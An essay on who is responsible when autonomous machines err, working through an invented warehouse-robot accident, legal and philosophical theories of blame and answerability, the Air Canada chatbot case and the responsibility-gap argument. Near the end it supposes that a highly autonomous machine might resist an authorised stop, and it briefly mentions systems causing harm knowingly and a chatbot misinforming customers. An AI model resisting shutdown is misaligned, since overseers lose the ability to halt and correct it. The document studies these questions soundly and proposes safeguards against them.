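# Human oversight of autonomous machines: who remains responsible when a robot makes a mistake

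## What counts as a machine's mistake, and what it means to be responsible for one

Human oversight of autonomous machines means having people watch robots, vehicles and programs that choose their own actions for a period of time, and step in when those actions go wrong. Engineers treat it as a safety measure. Lawyers and philosophers tend to consider it after an accident, when an injured person wants to know who is responsible. When a forklift injures someone, the people who might be responsible are usually the driver and whoever maintained the brakes. An autonomous machine has no driver, and sometimes even its maker cannot explain its actions.

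In an invented case, a warehouse robot carries a loaded pallet to a marked bay and lowers it onto the foot of a worker who has stepped in to pick up a loose strap. The overseer, at a desk forty metres away, is watching six such robots on one screen. She can stop any of them with a button, but at that moment she is looking at a different one. The warehouse company employs both people and bought the robots from a manufacturer. An integrator, a firm that fits machines to a particular site, set up the robots.

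In one version of the case, the robot follows a written rule to lower the pallet if the scanner finds nothing taller than ten centimetres in the bay. A programmer at the manufacturer picked ten centimetres so that scraps of shrink-wrap would not stop the robot. The toe of the worker's shoe is eight centimetres high, so the robot lowers the pallet.

In the other version, nobody wrote a rule about heights. The programmer trained the robot's software on thousands of camera images of bays, each marked by a person as clear or blocked. On the day of the accident, the software classed an occupied bay as clear. Few of the training images showed people bending down, which may or may not be why the software made the mistake.

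### What went wrong

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) distinguished two kinds of machine error. In "errors of functioning", a mechanical or electrical fault, such as a snapped lifting chain, makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. "Errors of conclusion" can arise only when people attach a meaning to the machine's output, and they occur when that output is false. In both versions, nothing in the robot broke and its statement "This bay is clear" was false, so the mistake was an error of conclusion.

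Safety engineers distinguish between errors, faults and failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definitions from an international standard: an error is a wrong state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result, a fault is the form the error takes in the software, and a failure occurs when the system can no longer do what its users require of it within specified limits. In the case of the written rule, the programmer's choice of ten centimetres was the error, the line of code was the fault, and the pallet on the foot was the failure. But the robot followed its rule exactly, so this counts as a failure only if the robot was also required to avoid hitting anyone.

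That is a common pattern. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out in discussing far larger accidents, a system can do its task well and still cause what its designers wanted to avoid, so an investigator has to trace the harm to the specification, the learning, the execution, or some interaction among them. The written rule was a bad specification. The trained robot probably learned badly, though the people who marked the images may also have had a poor idea of what "clear" meant.

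*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) adds that a harmful output counts as a mistake only if the system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend. A height threshold cannot know anything, so this condition makes little difference in the warehouse. It matters for more capable systems, where it distinguishes accidents from harm that a system causes knowingly.

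### Programmed machines and learning machines

The robot with the height rule is a programmed machine, which follows rules that people wrote and can read. The robot with the image classifier is a learning machine, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. It excludes systems that run only on rules people wrote for automatic execution, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error as an example of an AI system. However, the guidelines also count as AI an old-fashioned medical expert system, which draws conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied.

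The difference affects what an investigator can do after the accident. With the programmed robot, she can find the number in the code, identify who chose it and change it to five. With the learning robot, she can test the classifier on more pictures of feet and have it retrained, but she can't trace the mistake to a line of code. Turing expected this. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

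The difference between programmed and trained machines is easy to overstate. Programmed machines also surprise their programmers (Turing said that machines surprised him "with great frequency"). And a trained robot depends on decisions made by particular people at particular times, including which images to train it on and whether the tests were good enough.

Learning machines also differ in whether they keep learning after they are deployed. Some stop, and although such a machine's behaviour comes from its data, it no longer changes, so an investigator can give it the image from the accident and reproduce the mistake. Others keep changing in use, which the European Commission calls adaptiveness. The Commission treats this as optional for an AI system and notes that a system that has adapted may give a different result for the same input.

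Some robots already keep learning after they are deployed. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a 2026 experiment in which up to 96 robots pooled records of their attempts at a task. The training software took the moments before each failure, searched the pool for similar moments in successful attempts, and trained a shared model to imitate what the successful robots had done. The fleet then used the improved model. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or two failures in 120 test trials. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which deployment is a source of continual training.

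In the fleet experiment, robots on the same task could be running different versions of the model at the same time, so an investigator would first have to find out which version lowered the pallet and whether anyone had kept a copy. Human operators still marked each attempt as a success or a failure. In a warehouse that learned this way, an operator who marked a near miss as a success would be giving every robot that near miss to imitate.

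### Four senses of "responsible"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. For an accident, it helps to divide moral responsibility further into being to blame and having to answer for what happened. We can then ask who caused the accident, who is to blame, who has to answer for it and who has to pay, and each question can have a different answer.

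A person or thing can easily count as a cause of harm. Under the test that Porter and colleagues adopt, a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The loose strap, the worker's own step into the bay and the robot's descent are all causes by this test. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, imagine a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, and drops a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, and she would also be to blame for them if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

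Porter and colleagues set stricter conditions for blame: the person must have caused the harm, could practically have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of ordinary care. They apply these conditions to a crewless ship whose remote operator sees a collision coming and then loses the connection. He can't be blamed for failing to steer the ship away, but he might be to blame if he could have warned the other ship by radio and did not. Similarly, the warehouse overseer may have had no chance to stop this pallet, but she might be to blame if she had seen people walking into the bays all week and told no one.

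Answerability is the duty to explain and justify an outcome to the people it affected. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe it as being exposed to a demand for reasons before any question of blame arises. The person who answers may offer a justification (nothing was wrong with what we did) or an excuse (something was wrong, but it would be unfair to blame us for it). If neither holds up, blame may follow. On their account, a person can have this duty without being at fault, which other philosophers dispute.

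Liability means having to pay for a harm, and the law can impose it in several ways. Someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that this vicarious responsibility can fall on someone who did nothing to cause the harm. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), tort law treats an AI system much as it treats a dog, as an object that can injure people but cannot bear responsibility for it.

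In the pallet case the four senses could fall as follows.

| | Part in causing it | Possible blame | What they could have to explain | Possible payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Did not press stop | Ignored a danger she had time to act on | What she saw and did | For her own negligence, though her employer may pay instead |
| Employer | Gave one person six robots and let people walk into the bays | Knew the arrangement was unsafe | Why the work ran this way | For its own negligence or its employees' |
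| Integrator | Set up the bays and sensors | Skipped tests with people present | How it tested the site | For negligence or breach of contract |
| Manufacturer | Supplied the rule or the trained model | Sold the robot after too little testing | Why it judged the robot safe | For a defective product, even without carelessness |
| Programmer | Chose the ten centimetres, or the training images | Overlooked that warehouses contain feet | The reasons for that choice | For negligence, though the manufacturer may pay instead |

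Baum and colleagues argue that two parties can each owe a full account of the same mistake, and that holding one responsible does not leave less responsibility for the other. It may still be hard to work out what each contributed. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, the doors were open, nobody had checked them, and the design had weaknesses of its own. Lauwaert and Oimann stress that there were people to blame, and that the difficulty was to work out who was to blame for how much. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

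Replacing the written rule with a trained classifier mostly changes who can be blamed. Whoever wrote the rule chose the figure of ten centimetres and could have thought of shoes. The programmer who trained the classifier may have followed good practice throughout and had no way to foresee this error. Some philosophers argue that cases like hers create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

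Under the EU's new rules on defective products, a product that keeps learning after its launch can count as defective, and its manufacturer may be liable if it develops harmful behaviour that nobody expected, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained in *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024). The rules, set out in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

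### Monitoring and accountability

Monitoring is meant to prevent harm, while accountability means settling afterwards who must explain it, take the blame or pay. These require different tools. A light beam that halts the robot whenever someone crosses it would have prevented the foot injury, but it would not help explain an accident. A camera recording of the bay would be excellent for that, though it would not have prevented the injury.

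For the forward-looking part, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and judges it by whether harm becomes rarer and milder. The paper divides this work into layers. In the warehouse, the employee at the screen would provide real-time oversight, an engineer reviewing a month of near misses would provide systemic oversight, and a safety officer holding the firm to its legal duties would provide compliance oversight.

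Following the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, Baum and colleagues hold that what a person must answer for after something goes wrong depends on what she was supposed to guard against beforehand. That task should therefore be fair. Porter and colleagues ask whether the duty is clear, suits the setting, lies within the person's power and does not conflict with her other duties. The instruction "Watch six robots and prevent all injuries" is clear, but experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can follow it. An employer who never checked whether the task was possible has a weak case against the overseer. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

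### In the loop and on the loop

People loosely use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" to describe a person's position while a machine works. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define them by the person's causal role in the decision. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. One of their examples of a human on the loop is an operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard.

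At level five of an older, widely used scale of automation, a computer acts once a person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to object. This is one step on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind because the person's silence now lets the machine proceed instead of stopping it.

Suppose the pallet robot paused above every bay until the overseer pressed "lower". She would then be in the loop, and her pressing the button would be one of the causes of the broken foot. In the original case she did nothing, and it is less clear whether that was a cause. Baum and Laux hold that watching without stepping in makes no causal difference to the particular outcome when the action didn't require her consent. Porter and colleagues count omissions among causes. This matters because people can be blamed only for what they helped cause, so an employer who wants to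 blame the overseer needs her omission to count as a cause.

One person can also have different kinds of control over different actions of the same machine. A driver may have to confirm each lane change (in the loop) and be free to override the route (on the loop), while emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct. She can still set its sensitivity in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. A warehouse supervisor also has anticipatory control when he bars the robots from lowering pallets while anyone is in the aisle. Reviewing the logs every Friday is control after the event, since it can only change how the robots set down pallets from then on.

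Neither position makes anyone an overseer in the full sense. Baum and Laux require an overseer to be systematically prepared and able to monitor and intervene well enough to reduce the risk substantially. An employee who presses "lower" four hundred times a shift without looking is in the loop but isn't overseeing the machine.

### Three views of the pallet

One view is that a person must answer for the broken foot, because the robot cannot give reasons of its own and no penalty means anything to it. This holds whether a programmer wrote the rule or the robot learned its behaviour. A more pessimistic view is that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, since no one controlled or could foresee it. A third view is that the companies should answer rather than the worker who was watching, because they, not she, chose the robot, the layout and the number of screens.

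The views conflict less than they seem to, since one can hold that nobody is to blame for the trained robot's error and that somebody still owes the injured worker an explanation. Where they do conflict, much depends on facts. If bystanders and juries blame the overseer regardless of the theory, a duty to answer for the error may turn into blame in practice. If a person at a screen cannot catch such errors, putting her there protects the company more than the worker. It also matters whether the robot, its maker or nobody learns from the accident, and whether an employer can design the overseer's job so that she has real control over what she must answer for.

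## The view that a person must answer because a machine cannot

Most people expect a person or firm to answer for it when a robot drops a pallet on someone's foot. At least five arguments support that expectation, and its defenders often fail to distinguish them.

1. A machine cannot explain itself to the person it hurt, suffer a punishment or pay for the damage.
2. Someone must be able to stop harm while it is happening.
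3. Nobody takes care unless somebody bears the cost of carelessness.
4. The injured person has a claim to an explanation and a remedy.
5. Whoever sets a machine to work for gain should answer for what it does.

Some of these support monitoring and others accountability, and a company could satisfy most of them without naming any individual.

### What a machine cannot do

The warehouse robot cannot pay or be punished. It might be able to explain itself, since software can now produce fluent accounts of its own decisions, but these accounts may be false. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* gives the example of a system that reports feeling torn between two options, which doesn't show that it ever considered both. Even a true account of which pixels led the classifier to output "clear" would give only the cause of the accident. The injured worker also wants to know why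 anyone thought it acceptable to run the bay this way.

Even if a machine cannot answer for a mistake, it does not follow that a person must. Lightning cannot explain itself, suffer or pay either, and nobody answers for it. The argument needs a further reason to hold somebody else responsible, such as that people chose to put the robot there. It also concerns accountability, not monitoring, and the party held accountable can be a company, since a court can fine a company and order it to pay compensation, and its staff can explain what they did.

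The best-known statement of the argument is a page supposedly from IBM training material of 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". The date and the connection to IBM rest on one person's word. Willison (2025) recounts in *A computer can never be held accountable* that the page seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, when the Twitter user @bumblebike posted an image of it, saying it came from internal training. The original had turned up among a father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An archivist at IBM searched several times and found no copy, but that doesn't make the page a fake, since IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

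Writers now present the line's origin as established fact. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026) calls it a rule from an internal training manual, and an article on IBM's own website has quoted it in much the same way.

The page's conclusion doesn't follow. Even if a computer cannot answer for a decision, a manager can let it decide and answer for the result herself. Collard, who works for a security company, says IBM was right, but she proposes something milder than a ban. She wants every software agent to have a designated owner and fixed limits on what it can do, and she wants a human to authorise high-stakes steps such as payments.

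### Stopping harm and paying for carelessness

If a pallet is coming down on a worker's foot, someone needs to press the stop button. Deciding who pays compensation later won't prevent the injury, so this is an argument for monitoring. EU law accepts that argument for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act, which Baum and colleagues quote, requires that overseers be able to halt such a system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

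The argument seems to need an individual because a company cannot press a stop button. Sometimes, though, a device such as a light beam can stop the machine instead. An overseer is needed when stopping takes judgement, for instance if a sudden halt would leave a load hanging over someone's head. The argument also assumes that the overseer can notice the danger in time.

The argument from carelessness supports accountability as a way to prevent future accidents. If broken feet cost the warehouse company nothing, it has no financial reason to hire a second overseer or keep people out of the bays. Someone should therefore bear the cost, preferably someone who can reduce the danger. The overseer might watch the screen more closely if she had to pay, and the company might give her fewer robots to watch if it were liable. The argument also supports monitoring wherever it prevents enough harm to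 justify the expense. Because the argument does not depend on proof of fault, it helps explain strict liability for defective products.

Holding the company accountable is usually the better way to prevent further mistakes, but the people inside the company have to notice the cost. If the manager who assigned six robots to one overseer has left before the claim is made, or the payment is too small a part of a large budget to notice, nobody may take more care next time. That is a good reason to hold an individual accountable as well, provided she has some authority over staffing and money.

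### The victim's claim to an answer

The injured worker can ask for a remedy and an explanation. Both are matters of accountability, but they may come from different people or institutions. An insurer or a public fund could pay for treatment and lost wages even if nobody had done anything wrong. An explanation has to come from somebody who had a part in what happened.

Trained robots are the hard case, because perhaps nobody is at fault when they make a mistake. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people can owe an answer even then. He holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this "strict moral answerability" because it requires no fault. He does not claim that this is the only way to be answerable.

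Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He could not have foreseen the accident, but he caused it, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against collisions. Kiener concludes that the child's parents may demand an answer from him. The driver may reply briefly that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control, but he may not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him.

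Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when someone fails to do it. A parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today, but didn't, has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians remains after the accident. The next best thing he can do is acknowledge his part, say what precautions he took and assure the family that he respects their child's rights. If he refused, he would add disrespect to the original harm. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but grants that the argument is not conclusive.

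The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, holding that people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and that a driver who did everything right has no judgement to revise. Baum and colleagues, Kiener among them, reply that the driver could not avoid the child at that moment but had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, and that this is enough. Their reply explains how the driver differs from a bystander, but it is less clear that this difference makes him responsible. Shoemaker could agree that the driver should say all these things, but out of decency.

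Baum and colleagues say the injured worker has a right to the explanation. The person harmed has the power to oblige the other party to respond, and he keeps that power even if nobody can reconstruct how the machine reached its decision. The party who answers can still escape blame by showing that she took proper care, a defence that strict liability does not allow.

When Kiener replaces the driver with an autonomous vehicle, he finds many people who might have to answer, including the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, designers of the warning display and the user. He calls this an abundance of responsibility and thinks the real difficulty is dealing with it in practice. A worker with a broken foot may hear from five people who each took due care and still not know why he was hurt. In a later book, Kiener (2025) adds an account of taking responsibility, which might help if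 one of the five were willing to speak for the rest.

It is unsettled whether a company could answer in a person's place. Kiener takes answering to mean giving one's own reasons, which suits people better than firms. Baum and colleagues leave out cases where an institution deploys the machine, although that is the normal arrangement in warehouses. A company can send a manager to explain, but the worker is owed an explanation from someone who knows why the bay ran as it did.

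### Whoever profits, and the Air Canada chatbot

Lawyers have an old maxim that whoever acts through another acts personally. In International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business*, the lawyer and AI entrepreneur Sean Callagy applies it to software, saying that a business may put an agent to work if it accepts responsibility for what the agent does within its job. This supports accountability, and a company can easily meet the condition because it usually takes the profit. But profit may not be what matters. A fire brigade makes no money from a rescue robot, and most people would still expect the brigade to answer for it. Like the company, the brigade chose to use the machine.

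Callagy's example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the airline's reduced bereavement rate. The website's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that said customers could not claim the rate after travelling.

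Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto that day for $794.98 and a return flight on 16 November for $845.38. He applied for the reduced rate on 17 November, but the airline would not pay. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

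Moffatt claimed $880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was misleading and that relying on it was reasonable.

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Collard reports that the airline wanted the tribunal to treat the chatbot as a separate entity, which is how Rivers summed up the argument. He called it "a remarkable submission". Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have excused it from liability for what its telephone staff told customers, so it had little to do with machines.

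Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never supplied the text. Rivers ordered it to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (He made two errors of his own, of ten dollars each. On his own figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

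The decision has little force as precedent. Callagy acknowledges that the tribunal's rulings apply only to the parties, and Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. In an email to fellow lawyers that week, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law, which had dealt with people's liability for pre-programmed tools.

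Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision doesn't establish whether it was a learning machine. Rivers relied on carelessness, which he found without asking who had built or tested the chatbot. He didn't rely on the maxim about acting through another or on the airline's profit. The case illustrates that a customer can get a remedy from a company without anyone identifying an employee to blame.

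### Could a machine answer for itself?

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders deny that only people can be moral agents. They define an agent as something interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (experience can change the rules it acts on). They count an agent as moral if its actions can do moral good or harm, whether or not it has a mind. A warehouse robot that keeps learning on the job would probably qualify, but the robot with the ten-centimetre rule probably would not, because experience doesn't change its rule.

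Floridi and Sanders call an artificial agent "accountable" if it is the source of a harm, but reserve "responsible" for beings with intentions. Their sanctions for a harmful agent are modification, disconnection and deletion. A warehouse might do all of this to a robot as ordinary maintenance, and a worker the robot had injured would receive no explanation or money.

In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several legal options for paying for damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. This idea has a precedent, since the law already treats companies as persons. Parliament also stated that, for the time being, responsibility had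 to lie with a human.

In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter objecting to the European Parliament's idea of legal personality for robots. They argued that a company is a poor model for a robot that would stand alone, because a company has people who direct and represent it. Funding is another difficulty, since a robot has only the money that somebody gives it. If the victim could claim only from the robot's own fund, the firm that owned the robot would have capped its liability. Compulsory insurance could pay the victim without giving the firm that protection. In 2020, the Parliament stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

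According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, the philosopher Frank Martela argues that some AI agents already have free will in a functional sense, because they meet the conditions of agency, choice and control. One of his examples is Voyager, an AI agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. He thinks moral responsibility may be shifting from developers to the systems themselves.

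Martela draws partly on the philosopher Christian List. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List's approach for confusing functional autonomy with the free will that responsibility requires. It argues that a responsible being must be able to revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values, which takes consciousness and emotions that current AI systems lack. It also warns that the confusion helps people evade responsibility. *Freedom of Will as a Prerequisite for Criminal Liability* (2026) raises a similar objection in criminal law, holding that AI systems lack consciousness, free will and legal personality.

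Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* makes the point about goals without relying on emotions. An AI agent can form unexpected sub-goals, but they have meaning only within aims that people set, just as running past a defender has a point only within a game of football. But the origin of a goal can't settle responsibility by itself, because employees pursue their employers' goals and are still responsible for what they do. Unlike the pallet robot, though, an employee can refuse an order or resign.

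### Six capacities for responsible autonomy

In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, the neuroscientist Paul Verschure (2026) gives a more detailed list of what a responsible agent would need. He treats free will as a form of control that comes in degrees, and proposes six capacities that are all necessary for it.

| Capacity | What the agent can do | What happens without it |
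|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Separate its internal workings from immediate events and simulate what is not in front of it | It only reacts to stimuli |
| Endogenous drive | Form goals out of needs of its own | It passes on goals that others supply |
| Leeway | Generate real alternatives from its own model and history | It has only one option |
| Normative self-governance | Infer other people's norms and hold back impulses that break them | It acts on its drives without evaluating them |
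| Diachronic integrity | Keep to commitments over time despite disturbances | Its goals dissolve when something interrupts |
| Experiential ownership | Recognise its actions as its own | It acts but cannot attribute the act to itself |

Verschure's companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), describes a test for these capacities. Testers start by assuming that the system has none of them. They then interfere with the mechanism behind each capacity and check whether the system's internal state changes as the theory predicts. Good behaviour is not enough, since a system may follow a rule only because a filter blocks everything else.

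Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* reports Verschure's conclusion that no current AI system has achieved responsible autonomy. He applied the framework to two security incidents of 2026 and found that the systems fell short on at least three of the six capacities, which he took as a sign of failures by their developers. However, the companion paper states that no system has yet gone through the full assessment and that the study of the incidents did not involve access to the systems' internals. Verschure also predicts, without having measured it, that an AI system with external guardrails would score at the bottom on drive, leeway and ownership.

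Verschure's conclusion therefore rests on his own theory, a partial test and the presumption that a machine is not responsible unless shown otherwise. That presumption seems right for deciding who must answer, because a company that keeps its system closed to inspection should not be able to claim that the system is responsible for itself. In such cases Verschure leaves accountability with the designer. He does not settle how the designer should share it with the company that uses the machine, and The Brighter Side of News notes that the two papers leave questions of legal responsibility open.

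Even a machine with all six capacities would need someone who could stop it. Verschure points out that an authorised stop would threaten the needs such a machine acts on, so it might resist. He proposes a built-in stop that the deployer sets and the machine cannot unlearn or trade away.

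## The view that learning machines leave nobody who can fairly be blamed

Someone may owe the injured worker an explanation even if nobody did anything wrong. Blame is harder to assign, especially if the robot learned its behaviour. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines increasingly cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. Even a perfect investigation of such a case would find nobody to blame, whereas after the Zeebrugge ferry disaster the difficulty was in dividing the blame.

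### Matthias's argument

The argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over the machine.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes this knowledge and control from the maker to the operator, because it sets out what the machine will do in normal use.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so no manual can set out what it will do, and neither the maker nor the operator can predict how it will act in a given situation.
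4. Therefore neither of them has enough knowledge and control to be fairly held responsible for what it does.
5. Since there is no better candidate, nobody is responsible.

Matthias illustrates the role of the manual with a candle, whose instructions everyone knows without reading them. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

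Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. For example, a technician on Earth might steer a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle might fall into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. He worries that learning machines are making such cases more common. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a small child.

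### What the programmer loses

A programmer who writes every instruction herself can explain how the program works and is responsible for any errors in it. Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose this control.

| Kind of system | How it works | What the programmer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic system | Draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, and can add new ones | Control over the order in which the program runs, though she can still read and correct every rule |
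| Neural network | Adjusts the strength of its internal connections until its outputs match the training examples | The ability to read what the machine has learned, which she can now only test |
| Reinforcement learning | Tries out actions where it works and adjusts to the results | The separation between training and use, so that her tests go out of date |
| Genetic algorithm | Breeds possible solutions, written as strings of symbols, and keeps the most successful | The design of the solution, though she still chooses the symbols and their meaning |
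| Genetic programming | Breeds whole programs in the same way | Authorship of the code itself |
| Autonomous agent | Moves through a building or the internet and acts there without supervision | Closeness to the machine, so that she may hear of a fault too late to step in |

Some of these losses support the argument better than others. Matthias says that the symbolic system poses no great problem, since an engineer can inspect its rules. The autonomous agent works out of its programmer's sight, but so does a vacuum cleaner that follows fixed rules, so this loss has nothing to do with learning. His strongest case is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. Errors are part of how such a machine works, and its creator has to permit them.

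A manufacturer might try to replace the manual with a statistical guarantee. Matthias rejects this in a footnote, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, any one of them could still make an error. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) examines a demanding standard of this kind, probably approximately correct learning. A system meets it if, for any error rate ε and any probability δ, however small, it can use a reasonable amount of computing to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that errs in at most a share ε of cases. The standard assumes that the training examples are correctly labelled and come from a fixed distribution, which is often unrealistic. It also sets no limit on how bad the rare errors can be.

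If the pallet robot checks 2,000 bays a day and misjudges one in 10,000, it will make a mistake every five days on average. This average doesn't show whether the robot refused an empty bay or lowered a pallet into an occupied one. If few of the training images showed people bending down, the error rate may be much higher for bays with people in them.

### Running the argument on the two pallets

With the written rule, the manual can state that the robot lowers its load if the scanner finds nothing taller than ten centimetres. If it did, and the warehouse company still let people walk into the bays, the company had the knowledge and control that Matthias requires for responsibility. If the manufacturer promised in the manual that the robot would never lower a load onto a person, the manufacturer is responsible for breaking that promise.

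With the trained classifier, the manual can state that the robot lowers its load into bays it classes as clear, but not which bays those will be. The two versions differ at premise 3, and how much they differ depends on when the learning stopped. If the manufacturer fixed the software before delivery, the programmer could have tested it on any picture she liked, so she could have caught any error that reasonable testing would reveal. A person bending down in a warehouse is an ordinary test case, so this accident may not fall into a responsibility gap.

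Matthias has a stronger case if the robot keeps learning on the job, as the fleet of 96 robots did. The manufacturer may then learn little about the robot's behaviour in March from a test it passed in January, and the warehouse's own staff will have helped to train the robot, but somebody still decided to leave the learning switched on.

### War crimes and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow makes a similar argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine attacks deliberately, not through a targeting error. It may have judged that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow concludes that holding the programmer, the commanding officer or the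 machine itself responsible would be unsatisfactory.

He then adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects battles to become too fast for this.

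Little of Sparrow's argument applies to the warehouse. He thinks programmers and commanders are less responsible the more a machine acts for reasons of its own, but the pallet robot did not break someone's foot for reasons of its own. His moral premise, that it is wrong to use a machine when nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm it does, is also specific to war. Employers use ladders knowing that some falls will be nobody's fault, and few people think this is unethical.

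In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", the mismatch between people's desire to punish someone and the absence of anyone who deserves the punishment. He considers it much harder to close than gaps in liability. That seems right, because an insurer can pay compensation for someone else, but nobody can deserve punishment in their place. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) responds with an argument meant to discredit the intuitions behind the desire to punish. Even if that argument is sound, many people will probably still want to punish someone, and the overseer is the easiest person to find.

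### Foreseeable errors and the choice to deploy

Anyone familiar with trained classifiers could have predicted that the trained robot would misjudge some bays, and that a person might be in one of them, even though nobody could have predicted that it would misjudge this bay on this day. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that knowing the general risk is enough for responsibility.

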